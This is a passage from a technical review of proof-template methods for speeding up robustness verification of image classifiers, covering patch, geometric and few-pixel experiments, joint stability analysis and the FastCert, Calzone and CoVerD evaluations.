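The results below are for 2 × 2 patches on all four networks, with one whole-image template at each of layers 2 and 3.

| Network | Images proved | Queries proved | Queries matched | Time without templates | Time with templates | Speed-up |
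|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7×200 | 81% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.10 s | 1.10 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 9×500 | 66% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 2.70 s | 1.32 s | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 7×200 | 29% | 42.2% | 33.7% | 3.28 s | 2.45 s | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 9×500 | 28% | 46.2% | 34.2% | 5.48 s | 4.48 s | 1.2 |

With 3 × 3 patches, which give 676 queries on MNIST and 900 on CIFAR-10, the speed-ups were about 1.6 and 1.3.

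Of the first two percentages in each row, one counts queries and the other counts images, and an image counts as proved only if all of its queries succeed. On the smaller MNIST network, only 3% of queries failed, but 19 of the 100 images had at least one failure. The failures must be concentrated in those 19 images, where about 16% of queries failed on average. If they were spread evenly over all images, almost every image would have at least one.

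The share of images proved shows how often the user gets a guarantee against every patch. The share of queries proved matters more for the speed-up, because a query that DeepZ can't prove will almost never match a template and so saves no time.

The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10 mainly because fewer of its queries can be proved. If templates at layer 2 matched every provable query on the 7×200 networks, the formula, with the overheads of the worked case, would give a speed-up of about 2.8 on MNIST but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The low accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks probably plays a large part. Fischer et al. call the share of images proved "verified accuracy", which normally counts every misclassified image as a failure. If it does here, about half of the CIFAR-10 images could not produce any matches.

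The templates also matched a smaller share of the provable queries on the two CIFAR-10 networks (80% on the smaller and 74% on the larger) than on the smaller MNIST network (97%).

Even the modest CIFAR-10 gains may be overstated. With a template at layer 1 of the 7×200 network, only 0.1% of queries matched, so the run should have taken slightly longer than the baseline, but it took 9% less time. Something other than matches must have made the program with templates faster, and Fischer et al. don't discuss what. The difference is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, since the baseline took 3.27 seconds in one experiment and 3.28 in another. Measured against the layer 1 run instead of the baseline, the best CIFAR-10 speed-up falls from 1.41 to 1.28.

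### Rotation, contrast and brightness

Fischer et al. also timed verification against rotations of up to ±2 degrees combined with contrast changes of up to ±10% and uniform brightness shifts of up to ±1%, splitting these ranges into smaller and smaller pieces. They used 100 MNIST images, the 7×200 network and a single template.

| Intervals per range | Queries per image | Images proved | Queries proved | Queries matched | Time without templates | Time with templates | Speed-up |
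|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 73% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s | 1.6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91% | 94.8% | 91.0% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s | 2.4 |
| 8 | 512 | 93% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 95% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s | 2.9 |

The query counts come from Das and colleagues. The original description mentions only splitting the rotation, which would mean 4 to 10 queries per image, but the times fit Das and colleagues' larger counts, which give 38 to 48 milliseconds per query in every row.

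A patch query on the same network took about 3 milliseconds. Geometric queries probably take longer because they can change almost any pixel, so their zonotopes start with as many as 784 generators, as they do for whole-image noise. A trial proof for the template should therefore take about as long as a geometric query, and making the template should take the time of far fewer full proofs than the 21 needed for patches.

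The measured times support this. The formula gives speed-ups of 1.6, 2.5, 2.8 and 2.9 if λ is set to 8 to fit the data and we assume that each comparison takes 2% as long as a proof and every match happens at layer 2. The fit is close for a formula with one adjustable number, although errors in the simplifying assumptions may partly cancel out.

The formula also separates the two reasons the speed-up grows with finer cuts. Smaller input regions have smaller shapes, which match more often, and the time spent building the template is spread over more queries. Starting from 64 queries and a speed-up of 1.6, raising only the match rate to 94.9% would give a speed-up of about 2.1, and raising only the number of queries to 1,000 would give about 2.0, so the two effects are about equally important.

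Ten intervals per range gave the largest speed-up, but took 13.38 seconds per image even with templates, over four times as long as four intervals without them. Templates let the user divide each range more finely with little added time. Six intervals with templates took 3.81 seconds, only slightly longer than four intervals without them, and verified 91 images instead of 73.

### Where three templates beat one

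Fischer et al. split rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 queries. They compared using one, two and three templates, made from noise around equally spaced rotations of the image.

| Templates | Queries matched | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 11.79 s |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.15 s |
| 2 | 41.1% | 9.21 s |
| 3 | 58.5% | 8.34 s |

With λ = 8 again, each additional template at layer 2 has to raise the match rate by about 8.4 percentage points to offset the time it adds. The second template raised it by only 3.1 points, and the run became slightly slower. Three templates raised it by 20.5 points over one, more than the 16.8 points needed to offset two additional templates, and the speed-up rose from 1.29 to 1.41.

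The second template adds so little because the two templates are centred at −20 and 20 degrees, which leaves out the upright image. A single upright template matches 38.0%, or about 30 degrees of rotation, while the two tilted templates together cover only about 33 degrees. Noise around a tilted digit therefore covers about half as much as noise around an upright one, perhaps because the network was trained on mostly upright digits and is closer to misclassifying tilted ones. With three templates, one is upright again and the other two extend its coverage. An even number of equally spaced templates always leaves out the upright image, so a user who wants two would probably do better to keep one at 0 degrees.

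DeepZ proved 82.1% of the queries in this experiment, but it proved the whole ±40-degree range for only 15% of the images. For the other 85%, the templates speed up a run that does not prove the whole range. Stopping at the first failed query, as FANC does, might save more time on those images than the templates do.

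## Recognising networks on which templates do not pay

Fischer et al. got their speed-ups on networks trained for provable resistance to patches. On other networks, the same set-up can slow the verifier down. Das and colleagues looked for a property of the queries that explains the difference, and found that it matters which neurons are unstable and whether they are the same from one query to the next.

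### Why scattered instability spoils a template

Any neuron that is unstable in a query must also be unstable in a matching template. A template that matches several queries must therefore be unstable at every neuron where at least one of them is:

Unstable(T) ⊇ Unstable(Q₁) ∪ … ∪ Unstable(Qₘ).

At a layer with ten neurons, one query might be unstable at neurons 1 and 2, a second at neurons 3 and 4, and a third at neurons 5 and 6. Each query has only two unstable neurons, but a template for all three has at least six. If all three were unstable at neurons 1 and 2, the template might need only those two.

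This can make a proof fail. Suppose that each unstable neuron ranges over [−1, 1] before the ReLU, that the other neurons are always off, and that the right class leads its only rival by 5 minus the sum of the ten ReLU outputs. Each query turns on at most two neurons, so the sum is at most 2, the lead is at least 3, and the proof succeeds. However, the template for all three queries contains a point where six outputs equal 1 and the lead is −1. The property is false at that point, so no verifier can prove the template.

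A template for only two of the queries has four unstable neurons and a lead of at least 1, so it is valid. More templates can therefore help when instability is scattered, but each takes time to build, and a template that covers a single query saves no time.

The argument gives the minimum number of unstable neurons in a template, but not the number at which the proof must fail, which depends on the later layers and on how far each interval crosses zero. For example, a neuron with the interval [−0.01, 5] is unstable, yet DeepZ's rule leaves a gap of less than 0.01 between its upper and lower edges.

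A template can also be unstable at a neuron that is stable in every query. If the neuron's interval is [1, 2] in some queries and [−2, −1] in others, it is always on in the first group and always off in the second, but the template has to cover [−2, 2]. Das and colleagues mention this possibility but saw no such cases in their experiments.

For patches and sparse pixel changes, no neuron can be always on in one query and always off in another. Every query region contains the original image, so every interval for a neuron contains its value on that image. If that value is positive, the neuron can't be always off in any query, and if it is negative, the neuron can't be always on. Most query regions for rotations leave out the original image, so a neuron could be always on in one query and always off in another. This is more likely over a wide range of angles than over the ±2 degrees in this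 study.

### The joint stability curve

Das and colleagues measure how widely the instability is scattered. For each neuron j in a layer, let sⱼ be the share of queries in which it is stable. Joint stability at percentile p is then

JS(p) = the share of the layer's neurons with sⱼ ≥ p.

At p = 1, the count includes only neurons that are stable in every query. In the ten-neuron example, four neurons are stable in all three queries and six are stable in two. The table compares this with the case where all three queries are unstable at the same two neurons.

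| Unstable neurons | JS(p) for p up to 2/3 | JS(p) for p above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A different pair in each query | 100% | 40% |
| The same pair in each query | 80% | 80% |

The area under the curve is the average share of stable neurons per query. It is 80% in both cases, so we tell them apart by the shape of the curve. A flat curve means that the same neurons are unstable in query after query, and a steep drop towards p = 1 means that the unstable neurons vary from query to query.

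The curve also limits the share of neurons that can be stable in a template. If a template matches a share ρ of the queries, each of its stable neurons is stable in all of those queries, so sⱼ ≥ ρ for each of them. The template can therefore have at most a share JS(ρ) of its neurons stable. If JS(0.8) is 30%, for example, any template that matches 80% of the queries is unstable at 70% or more of the neurons.

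A high value of JS(ρ) doesn't show that a good template exists. Suppose there are ten queries and ten neurons, and each query makes a different neuron unstable. Every neuron is stable in 90% of the queries, so JS(0.9) is 100%. But a template that covers any nine of the queries must have nine unstable neurons. Only JS(1) gives the exact size of the union of unstable neurons, and it applies to a template that covers every query, while a useful template can cover fewer.

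### Six ways of training the same network

The study used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six ways. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) describe three of these (PGD, SABR and TAPS) in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) introduce CURE in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*.

- Standard training aims only at accuracy on unaltered images.
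- PGD, short for projected gradient descent, looks for an adversarial example near each training image by taking repeated small steps that increase the network's error, and trains on the result.
- CPD trains for provable resistance to patches.
- SABR uses PGD to find a nearly worst-case image, then trains on the box bounds of a small box around it.
- TAPS uses box bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other.
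- CURE trains for provable resistance to two kinds of noise at once. One limits the change to each pixel, and the other limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

For each network, Das and colleagues took 100 images and used DeepZ to propagate queries from three families: random sparse pixel changes, 2 × 2 patches and, on MNIST only, rotations combined with contrast and brightness changes. At every ReLU layer they recorded which neurons were unstable and how many queries fitted one template made from noise. The results below are for sparse pixel changes, and the other two families showed similar trends.

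CPD, SABR, TAPS and CURE, the four methods that train for certification, generally gave higher match rates than standard and PGD training. The difference was mostly in the early layers on MNIST but appeared at every layer on CIFAR-10. With one template at layer 2 of the MNIST networks, the match rate was roughly 80% for TAPS and under 60% for CPD. For CURE, it was around 60–80% from layer 2 onwards.

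Templates at later layers can still be useful on an MNIST network where templates at early layers match almost nothing. In the experiment with larger sets of changed pixels, templates at layers 2 and 3 matched only 0.5% of queries on the PGD-trained MNIST network, but the match rate rose to 88.7% when FastCert chose the layers and the number of templates.

In the same experiment, the training method alone did not reliably predict the match rate. On MNIST, templates at layers 2 and 3 matched 56.0% of queries on a standard network and 43.7% on a CURE network. On CIFAR-10, the match rate on the CURE network was only 3.5%, although DeepZ could prove 94.8% of the queries. Das and colleagues left out SABR and TAPS networks because the verifiers proved far fewer of the experiment's queries on them. A good match rate on one set of queries may therefore not carry over to another.

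### Why training for certification helps

Networks trained for certification have fewer unstable neurons. Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated the share of unstable neurons by adding random noise to an image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched on or off between copies. This method can miss an unstable neuron but can't count a stable one by mistake. Adversarial training left far fewer unstable neurons than standard training, and certified training left fewer still. With noise of 0.1 on MNIST, a network trained on box bounds had about a third as many as one trained with a recent adversarial method. These were convolutional networks under whole-image noise, so the exact ratios may not apply to patches or sparse changes.

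*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) explains that training on box bounds tends to push neurons into being always off, because that state gives the tightest bounds. This makes template matching easier, since a neuron that is off in two queries outputs 0 in both, so the queries don't differ at that neuron.

Fewer unstable neurons also mean tighter bounds, which let the verifier make templates from stronger noise. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) uses the number of unstable neurons as an indicator of how loose a verifier's approximation is.

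Templates can do badly on PGD-trained networks even where the queries are easy to prove. DeepZ proved 92.6% of the queries in the experiment where only 0.5% matched a template. The reason may be that the templates come from noise, and robustness to noise is much harder to prove on such networks. In the benchmark of Mao, Balauca and Vechev, a PGD-trained MNIST network withstood attacks with noise of 0.1 on 98.97% of test images, yet a more precise verifier than DeepZ proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If the networks of Das and colleagues behave similarly, the template has to come from much fainter noise, and a query that turns black pixels white may not fit inside it. The value of ε that the template search returns would show whether this is the cause.

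None of this proves that stability causes matches, since certified training changes much else about a network. A more direct test would be to add a penalty for unstable neurons to another training method and measure the match rate again. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that such a penalty cut the average number of neurons labelled unstable on an MNIST network from 290.5 to 105.4, with a 0.26% loss of accuracy.

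### Where joint stability and match rates disagree

Das and colleagues found that, in nearly all cases, layers with higher joint stability also had higher match rates. At the first layer, joint stability usually dropped quickly as p increased, and almost no queries matched, probably because each neuron there has its own weights on the pixels, so changing different pixels makes different neurons unstable. The MNIST networks trained with SABR and TAPS were exceptions: their joint stability was steadier as p increased, and some queries matched even at layer 1. At later layers, joint stability changed less with p and more queries matched.

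Depth could explain part of this correlation, since the verifier may be able to prove larger templates at later layers regardless of joint stability. Comparing different networks at the same layer is more informative, and some of those comparisons don't fit the pattern.

The clearest exceptions are the standard and PGD networks on CIFAR-10. Their early layers have high joint stability but very few matches. Das and colleagues point out that a neuron's intervals can differ widely between queries even when it is stable in all of them. For example, a neuron with the value 5 for the original image may have the interval [1, 6] in one query and [4, 40] in another. It is always on in both, but a template for both has to cover [1, 40]. The ReLU adds no imprecision at this neuron, but the wide interval passes into later layers and may make the proof fail.

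Das and colleagues suggest that the early layers on CIFAR-10 have not yet distilled the image enough, and that this happens in earlier layers on MNIST because its images are simpler. Another possible explanation is that robustness to noise is hard to prove on such networks, which would keep the template small and produce the same result. The published curves are consistent with both explanations, but comparing each unmatched query with the template would help distinguish them. If the queries extend beyond the template at most neurons, the template is probably too small. If they do so at only a few neurons, and these differ from query to query, the queries vary too much.

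CURE on MNIST is an exception where templates are useful even though joint stability drops at the strictest percentiles. Around 60–80% of queries match from layer 2 onwards. Joint stability is low at p = 1 because a template for nearly every query would need many unstable neurons. It is still high at percentiles of 60–80%, so a template that leaves out the most difficult queries can be much more stable.

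Low joint stability at the target match rate is therefore a good reason to expect failure. High joint stability is much weaker evidence of success, because joint stability doesn't measure interval widths or template size. It also gives no estimate of the time saved, and FastCert relies on sampled match rates instead.

### Why convolutional layers delay matches

Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the image, so a patch strongly affects a few neurons and leaves the rest unchanged. Whole-image noise weakly affects all of them, which makes it hard for the set of activations the noise can produce to contain the set the patch can produce.

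In a 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights all have the same size w, noise of size ε can move a neuron by at most 9εw, but a 2 × 2 patch inside the window can move it by up to 4w. The noise range is therefore sure to cover the patch's effect only if ε is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. In a fully connected layer with equal weights on all 784 pixels, an ε of 4/784, or about 0.005, is enough.

Further convolutions mix the pixels only gradually. If we again assume equal weights and ignore the ReLUs, the box bounds give these noise levels for the neuron the patch affects most.

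| Layers so far | Noise needed to contain any 2 × 2 patch |
|---|---|
| 1 convolution | 0.44 |
| 2 convolutions | 0.31 |
| 3 convolutions | 0.23 |
| 4 convolutions | 0.19 |
| 4 convolutions and 1 fully connected layer | 0.005 |

Trained weights are not equal, so these are not predictions for a real network, but they show why matches tend to appear only after a layer that pools information from the whole image. Before that layer, the patch's effect is concentrated on a few neurons, and the noise at those neurons is too weak to cover it.

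Convolution also spreads instability across the layer, because patches in different places affect different neurons. Joint stability can fail to show this. With a 3 × 3 filter, at most 16 of the 729 patches on an MNIST image overlap any one neuron's window. Every neuron in the first layer is therefore stable in at least 97.8% of the queries, apart from rounding, and JS(0.9) is 100% whatever the weights are. A template for all the patches might still have to be unstable at every neuron. For a convolutional layer, JS(p) is informative only when p is very close to 1.

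When templates are placed after all the convolutional layers, as in the original method of Sprecher and colleagues, a match saves none of the time spent on those layers, which may be most of the verification time. Das and colleagues matched 72.0% of sparse pixel changes on a convolutional MNIST network, but verification ran only 1.06 times as fast as without templates. The match rate can also be lower on convolutional networks, even with templates placed after the convolutions. Ugare and colleagues matched 71% of patches with templates at the first fully connected layer of a lightly compressed convolutional MNIST network, compared with 99% on a fully connected network.

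### Checking a new network

A small trial can show whether templates are worth using on a new network. It needs a few images, about 200 randomly chosen queries per image, and the running-time formula from the timing experiments.

1. **Run the ordinary verifier on the sample.** Record the share of queries it proves, and keep each query's intervals at every layer. Also time the layers separately if the network has convolutions, since the formula assumes that all layers take equally long.
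2. **Calculate the break-even match rate for each layer.** With the costs assumed earlier for 729 patches and seven layers, it is 6.6% at layer 2, 11% at layer 4 and 33% at layer 6. If the share of proved queries is below the break-even rate at every layer, stop here, because queries that the verifier can't prove almost never match.
3. **Compute joint stability from the stored intervals.** If JS(p) is close to zero when p equals a layer's break-even rate, any template that pays for itself would have to be unstable at almost every neuron, so that layer is a poor candidate. Joint stability at p = 1 will look better on a sample than on the full set, because each further query can only add unstable neurons.
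4. **Make one whole-image noise template per image and count the matches at each remaining layer.** If no layer exceeds its break-even rate, run the full set of queries without templates.

If joint stability was high, ε is worth checking before giving up at the fourth step. When ε is very small on most images, a second trial can use two or four templates made from smaller masks. The network is probably unsuitable for this method if that trial also stays below the break-even rate.

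A sample of 200 queries is large enough for most decisions. At a true match rate of 10%, the estimate for one image has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the estimate is that close to the break-even rate, a wrong choice adds little verification time, because the verifier takes about as long with templates as without them. Differences between images can matter more than this sampling error, so templates may still save time on some images even if the network fails the trial on average. FastCert therefore repeats the trial for every image.

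## Sparse pixel changes with tens of thousands of queries per image

Das and colleagues built FastCert for sparse pixel changes. A full guarantee against an attacker who changes any three pixels can take tens of thousands of queries per image, compared with 729 for patches on MNIST. Each query may also vary 100 or more pixels at once, whereas a patch query varies four.

### Covering many small sets with fewer large ones

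An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to verify one at a time, so verifiers check larger sets. If a network's classification stays the same whatever values 20 chosen pixels take, it also stays the same when only three of them change, because the box of possible inputs for the three pixels lies inside the box for the 20. One proof for the set of 20 therefore replaces 1,140 proofs for the sets of three inside it.

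Together, the larger sets must contain every triple in the image. Mathematicians call a collection of n-element sets that contains every c-element set at least once a covering design. For an image with seven pixels and an attacker who changes two, seven sets of three are enough:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Each set contains three pairs, and seven pixels form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, so every pair appears exactly once and seven proofs replace 21.

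Larger sets are harder to verify because more pixels vary at once. If the proof for {1,2,3} fails, the verifier can still check {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} separately, which adds three queries. With f failures the total is 7 + 3f, so the covering saves queries if at most four of the seven sets fail.

For a real image, the covering must contain at least as many sets as the number of pixel triples in the image divided by the number of triples in one set.

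| Pixels per set | Triples in each set | Fewest sets that could cover an MNIST image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 80,007,984 |
| 10 | 120 | 666,734 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 70,183 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 4,083 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 495 |

Actual coverings need more sets than this, because some triples inevitably fall into several sets. The number of sets also rises steeply with the number of pixels the attacker can change. For five pixels, a covering by sets of 100 pixels needs at least 32,000 sets.

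### Calzone and CoVerD

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduces Calzone, a verifier based on this idea. For each image, it works as follows.

1. **Sample.** Draw random pixel sets of many sizes, up to 99 pixels, and try to prove each one. This gives an estimated success rate and an average proof time for every size.
2. **Plan.** For each size, choose the smaller size to fall back on after a failure. The expected time for a set is the time of one proof plus, if it fails, the expected time for all the smaller sets that replace it. Calzone finds the plan with the shortest expected time by dynamic programming, working up from the smallest sets.
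3. **Cover and prove.** Cover the image with sets of the chosen starting size and send each one to an incomplete verifier.
4. **Refine.** Replace each set that fails with a covering of that set by smaller ones, and repeat.
5. **Solve exactly.** If a set fails when it is already as small as the attacker's budget, pass it to a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which either proves it or finds an adversarial example.

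The last step makes Calzone complete. Calzone typically takes minutes per image, and hours in the hardest five-pixel cases. An exact solver applied to the whole problem at once failed to scale even at three pixels.

Some of the most efficient coverings come from finite geometry and exist only for particular numbers of points, usually not 784. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, which takes such a covering for a larger number of points and keeps only as many points as the image has pixels. This can leave sets of different sizes, which CoVerD accepts but ordinary covering designs do not allow.

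For example, the seven-pixel covering can be adapted to an image with five pixels by deleting 6 and 7 from every set. This leaves {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5} and {1}. The set {1} can be dropped because it contains no pair, and the other six together contain all ten pairs.

The mix of sizes affects the running time, but building every candidate covering to compare them would take too long. CoVerD instead predicts each candidate's distribution of sizes from formulas for the mean and variance. In the example, the mean is 3 × 5/7, or about 2.1 pixels, including the set left with one pixel. CoVerD then builds only the chosen covering, one set at a time as needed.

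### Bounds that respect the attacker's budget

Both tools let every pixel in a set change at once. For a set of 100 pixels, that is far more than the three the attacker can change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, remove this excess.

Many verifiers bound a neuron by a linear function of the pixels and then find that function's lowest value over the input region. For example, the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 on the original image (−0.3, 0, 0.65). If pixel values range from −1 to 1, changing the three pixels can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The lowest value is −12 if all three pixels may change, but −10.6 if only two may, because the verifier then subtracts only the two largest reductions. In the small network this example comes from, bounds of this kind raise the lower bound on the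 output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output is never negative.

The difference grows with the size of the set. If each of 100 pixels can lower a neuron by 0.1, the ordinary bound allows a drop of 10, but an attacker limited to three pixels can cause a drop of only 0.3.

The geometry explains why no linear bound could do better. The set of all few-pixel changes is not convex, and its convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull consists of the images z in the pixel box with

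δ₁(z) + … + δₙ(z) ≤ c,

where c is the attacker's budget and δᵢ is the distance pixel i has moved, as a share of the distance available in that direction. A linear function has the same minimum over a region as over its convex hull, so adding up the c largest reductions gives the exact minimum for both.

Coverings are still needed with these bounds. Even for changes to a single pixel, applying the bounds to the whole image at once proved robustness for none of the 94 robust images on the largest MNIST network, and for none on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, though it did so for 94 of 97 on a fully connected MNIST network. Inside CoVerD, however, the bounds make much larger sets provable, so fewer sets are needed. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used them to make CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on the hardest benchmark for each network, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

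*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), a newer verifier, avoids many of the remaining queries. It can begin with a broad case such as "pixel 17 changes, and so may any two others", bound it directly, and split it only if the proof fails. An MNIST image has 784 such cases, one per pixel. FocusBranch first samples cases to decide whether to start from these broad cases, from a covering, or from the whole problem.

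At five pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 candidates, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds and 100 for the original CoVerD. At three pixels, FocusBranch took 4.7 seconds on average for a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, while CoVerD with the tighter bounds took 232 seconds on the same machine. Some of this advantage comes from processing many cases together on the GPU.

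### Many queries, but large ones

Coverings suit templates because they produce many queries with the same image, network and property. Das and colleagues use up to 75,000 per image. If making a template takes as long as 20 full proofs, it adds less than 0.03% to the time needed to prove 75,000 queries in full. Nearly all the overhead then comes from comparing queries with the template, and at layer 2 of a seven-layer network, a single template saves time overall if it matches more than about 3% of queries.

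Large sets of pixels make templates harder to match. Suppose again that a neuron in the first layer gives equal weight to all 784 pixels. Noise of about 0.004 on the whole image can move this neuron as far as any change to three pixels. To match a set of 100 pixels, the noise must reach 100/784, or about 0.13. On many networks, a verifier cannot prove robustness to that much noise, so any match must occur at a later layer.

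Calzone and CoVerD both favour large sets when planning queries, because each successful proof then covers more triples. As a result, many of their queries are only just provable. A template that contains such a query is usually harder to prove than the query itself, so few templates are both large enough to match and small enough to verify.

The tighter bounds could ease this, since a set of 100 pixels in which only three can change moves the equal-weight neuron no further than a set of three pixels does. But the planner would then choose larger sets, which would reduce the total number of queries. Das and colleagues cite the convex-hull work but ran FastCert only on queries that let every pixel in the set vary.

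### How FastCert decides

FastCert makes its choice separately for each image, before the main run.

1. **List the candidate layers.** Use the cost formula to compute the break-even match rate for one, two and four templates at each layer. Drop a layer if the rate exceeds 100% for all three numbers.
2. **Make the templates.** At each remaining layer, build a set of one template, a set of two and a set of four, using noise on different masks.
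3. **Try a sample.** Push 200 queries to the layer and count how many fit inside at least one template in the set.
4. **Apply the break-even test.** Reject a set of templates if its match rate on the sample is below the break-even rate.
5. **Choose.** At each layer where at least one set passes, keep the set with the highest match rate. If nothing passes at any layer, run the ordinary verifier without templates.

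With 75,000 queries, seven layers and comparisons that each take 2% of a full proof, the break-even match rates at layer 2 are about 3%, 6% and 11% for one, two and four templates. At layer 6, where a match saves only one layer, the rates are 14%, 28% and 57%.

The main run combines templates at the chosen layers. For one MNIST image on a network trained to resist patches, FastCert placed two templates at each of layers 2 and 3, and one at each of layers 4 and 5.

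The break-even test compares templates with no templates, but it does not find the fastest number of templates. Suppose one template at layer 2 matches 85% of queries and four match 87%. Both pass, and FastCert keeps the four because they match more. The extra matches save about 1.4% of the baseline time, while the three extra comparisons per query can add up to 6%. (The published pseudocode would keep the largest set that passes, but its comment refers to the best match rate, and the mixture of one and two templates in the example fits the comment.)

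Das and colleagues chose a sample of 200 queries after trying samples of 10 to 600 on ten images per network. The estimates varied a lot below about 150 queries and stabilized at around 200, where almost all were well above or well below the break-even rate. These trials used sets of 5 to 20 pixels, so they are weaker evidence of how well a small sample represents a workload that also contains sets of 100.

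When templates turned out to be useless, the time spent on the trial made verification with FastCert 1.6% slower on average. That is a small loss on 75,000 queries, but it equals the time for about 1,200 of them. Verifying all 729 patches on an MNIST image without the trial would take less time than that, so FastCert in its present form suits only very large workloads.

### What the evaluation found

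The evaluation used six MNIST and six CIFAR-10 networks. Calzone and CoVerD each generated 750,000 queries per network from ten images, for an attacker who changes three pixels. Das and colleagues ran every workload with DeepZ and again with boxes, for 48 configurations in total. They compared FastCert against verification without templates and against the fixed policy from earlier work, which puts one template at each of layers 2 and 3.

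Across the 48 configurations, the fixed policy ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times the speed of verification without templates, and it was slower than that baseline in 19. FastCert ran at 0.96 to 2.10 times the baseline speed and was slower than the baseline in seven. It was faster than the fixed policy in 46 configurations, equally fast in one and slower in one, and on average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy.

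The published times for all 48 runs add up to about 70 hours without templates, 66 hours with the fixed policy and 59 hours with FastCert. The following rows, all from Calzone's queries, show how much the results differ.

| Network and verifier | Queries proved | Match rate, fixed | Match rate, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large patch-trained, DeepZ | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
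| MNIST, large patch-trained, box | 92.8% | 62.9% | 98.7% | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| MNIST, PGD, DeepZ | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, CURE, DeepZ | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, convolutional patch-trained, DeepZ | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE, DeepZ | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, box | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.86 | 0.99 |

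The PGD-trained MNIST network is the clearest case for choosing layers automatically. FastCert gained time on it by using later layers, even though a match at a late layer saves little. Dividing the time saved by the match rate shows that each match saved roughly a sixth of the time a full proof takes, compared with about half on the large patch-trained network.

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with boxes, FastCert was faster than the fixed policy because it left templates out. Much of its average advantage over the fixed policy comes from cases like this, where it is only as fast as an ordinary verifier or slightly slower. Averaged over all 48 configurations, FastCert was about 1.24 times as fast as verification without templates, and the fixed policy was about 1.09 times as fast.

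The large gains are also concentrated on a few networks. FastCert achieved a speed-up of at least 1.2 in 20 configurations. Sixteen of these involve the fully connected networks trained for provable resistance to patches, the same kind of training that Fischer et al. used. The other four involve the standard and CURE networks on MNIST, with DeepZ. In the remaining 28 configurations, the speed-up was between 0.96 and 1.17.

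Das and colleagues report p = 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ for a statistical test across the 48 pairs. The test treats the pairs as independent, but each network appears four times with the same images. It would be fairer to count each of the twelve networks once. FastCert still does better on eleven of them, with almost no difference on the convolutional MNIST network, so the conclusion that it beats the fixed policy holds.

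The fixed policy is a weak baseline, however, because nobody had tuned its layers for pixel sets of this size. A stronger one would place one whole-image template at every layer from 2 onwards, with no trial. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the gain comes from FastCert's sampling and how much from using later layers.

Das and colleagues define the match rate as a share of all queries, but in eight of the 48 configurations FastCert's match rate exceeds the share of queries proved. All eight are on the CURE and large patch-trained MNIST networks. They do not explain why this happens.

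The match rate may count only provable queries, or it may come from the 200 sampled queries, which might contain smaller pixel sets than the full workload. Either way, the published match rates can't safely be used in the running-time formula. The speed-ups are unaffected because they come from measured running times.

Leaving out the SABR and TAPS networks probably makes the results look better. Fewer queries are provable on these networks, so templates would have saved less work there, even though they did well on the same networks for random pixel changes.

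### The part of the work that templates leave alone

FastCert's timings cover only the incomplete verifier. Calzone and CoVerD normally call the exact solver for any set of three pixels that the incomplete verifier can't verify, but Das and colleagues switched that step off. Templates don't speed up the solver, so the speed-up for a complete verification is smaller than those above, and it shrinks as the solver's share of the time grows.

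Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues count the tasks that go to the incomplete verifier and to the solver, but they don't report the solver's share of the running time. The convex-hull experiments allow an estimate of its upper limit. The tighter bounds help only when a set contains more pixels than the attacker may change. For the smallest sets they equal the ordinary bounds, so essentially the same sets still reach the solver. The solver's running time within CoVerD therefore can't be much longer than the total time of the faster convex-hull version.

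On a fully connected MNIST network with four pixels changed, CoVerD took 910 minutes in total to verify eight robust images and the faster version took 198, so the solver can account for at most about 22% of CoVerD's time. On the largest convolutional MNIST network with three pixels changed, the totals for eight images were 486 and 383 minutes, so the limit is 79%. The solver's true share may well be high on this network, since Deng and colleagues report that verifying it relies heavily on the solver even at three pixels.

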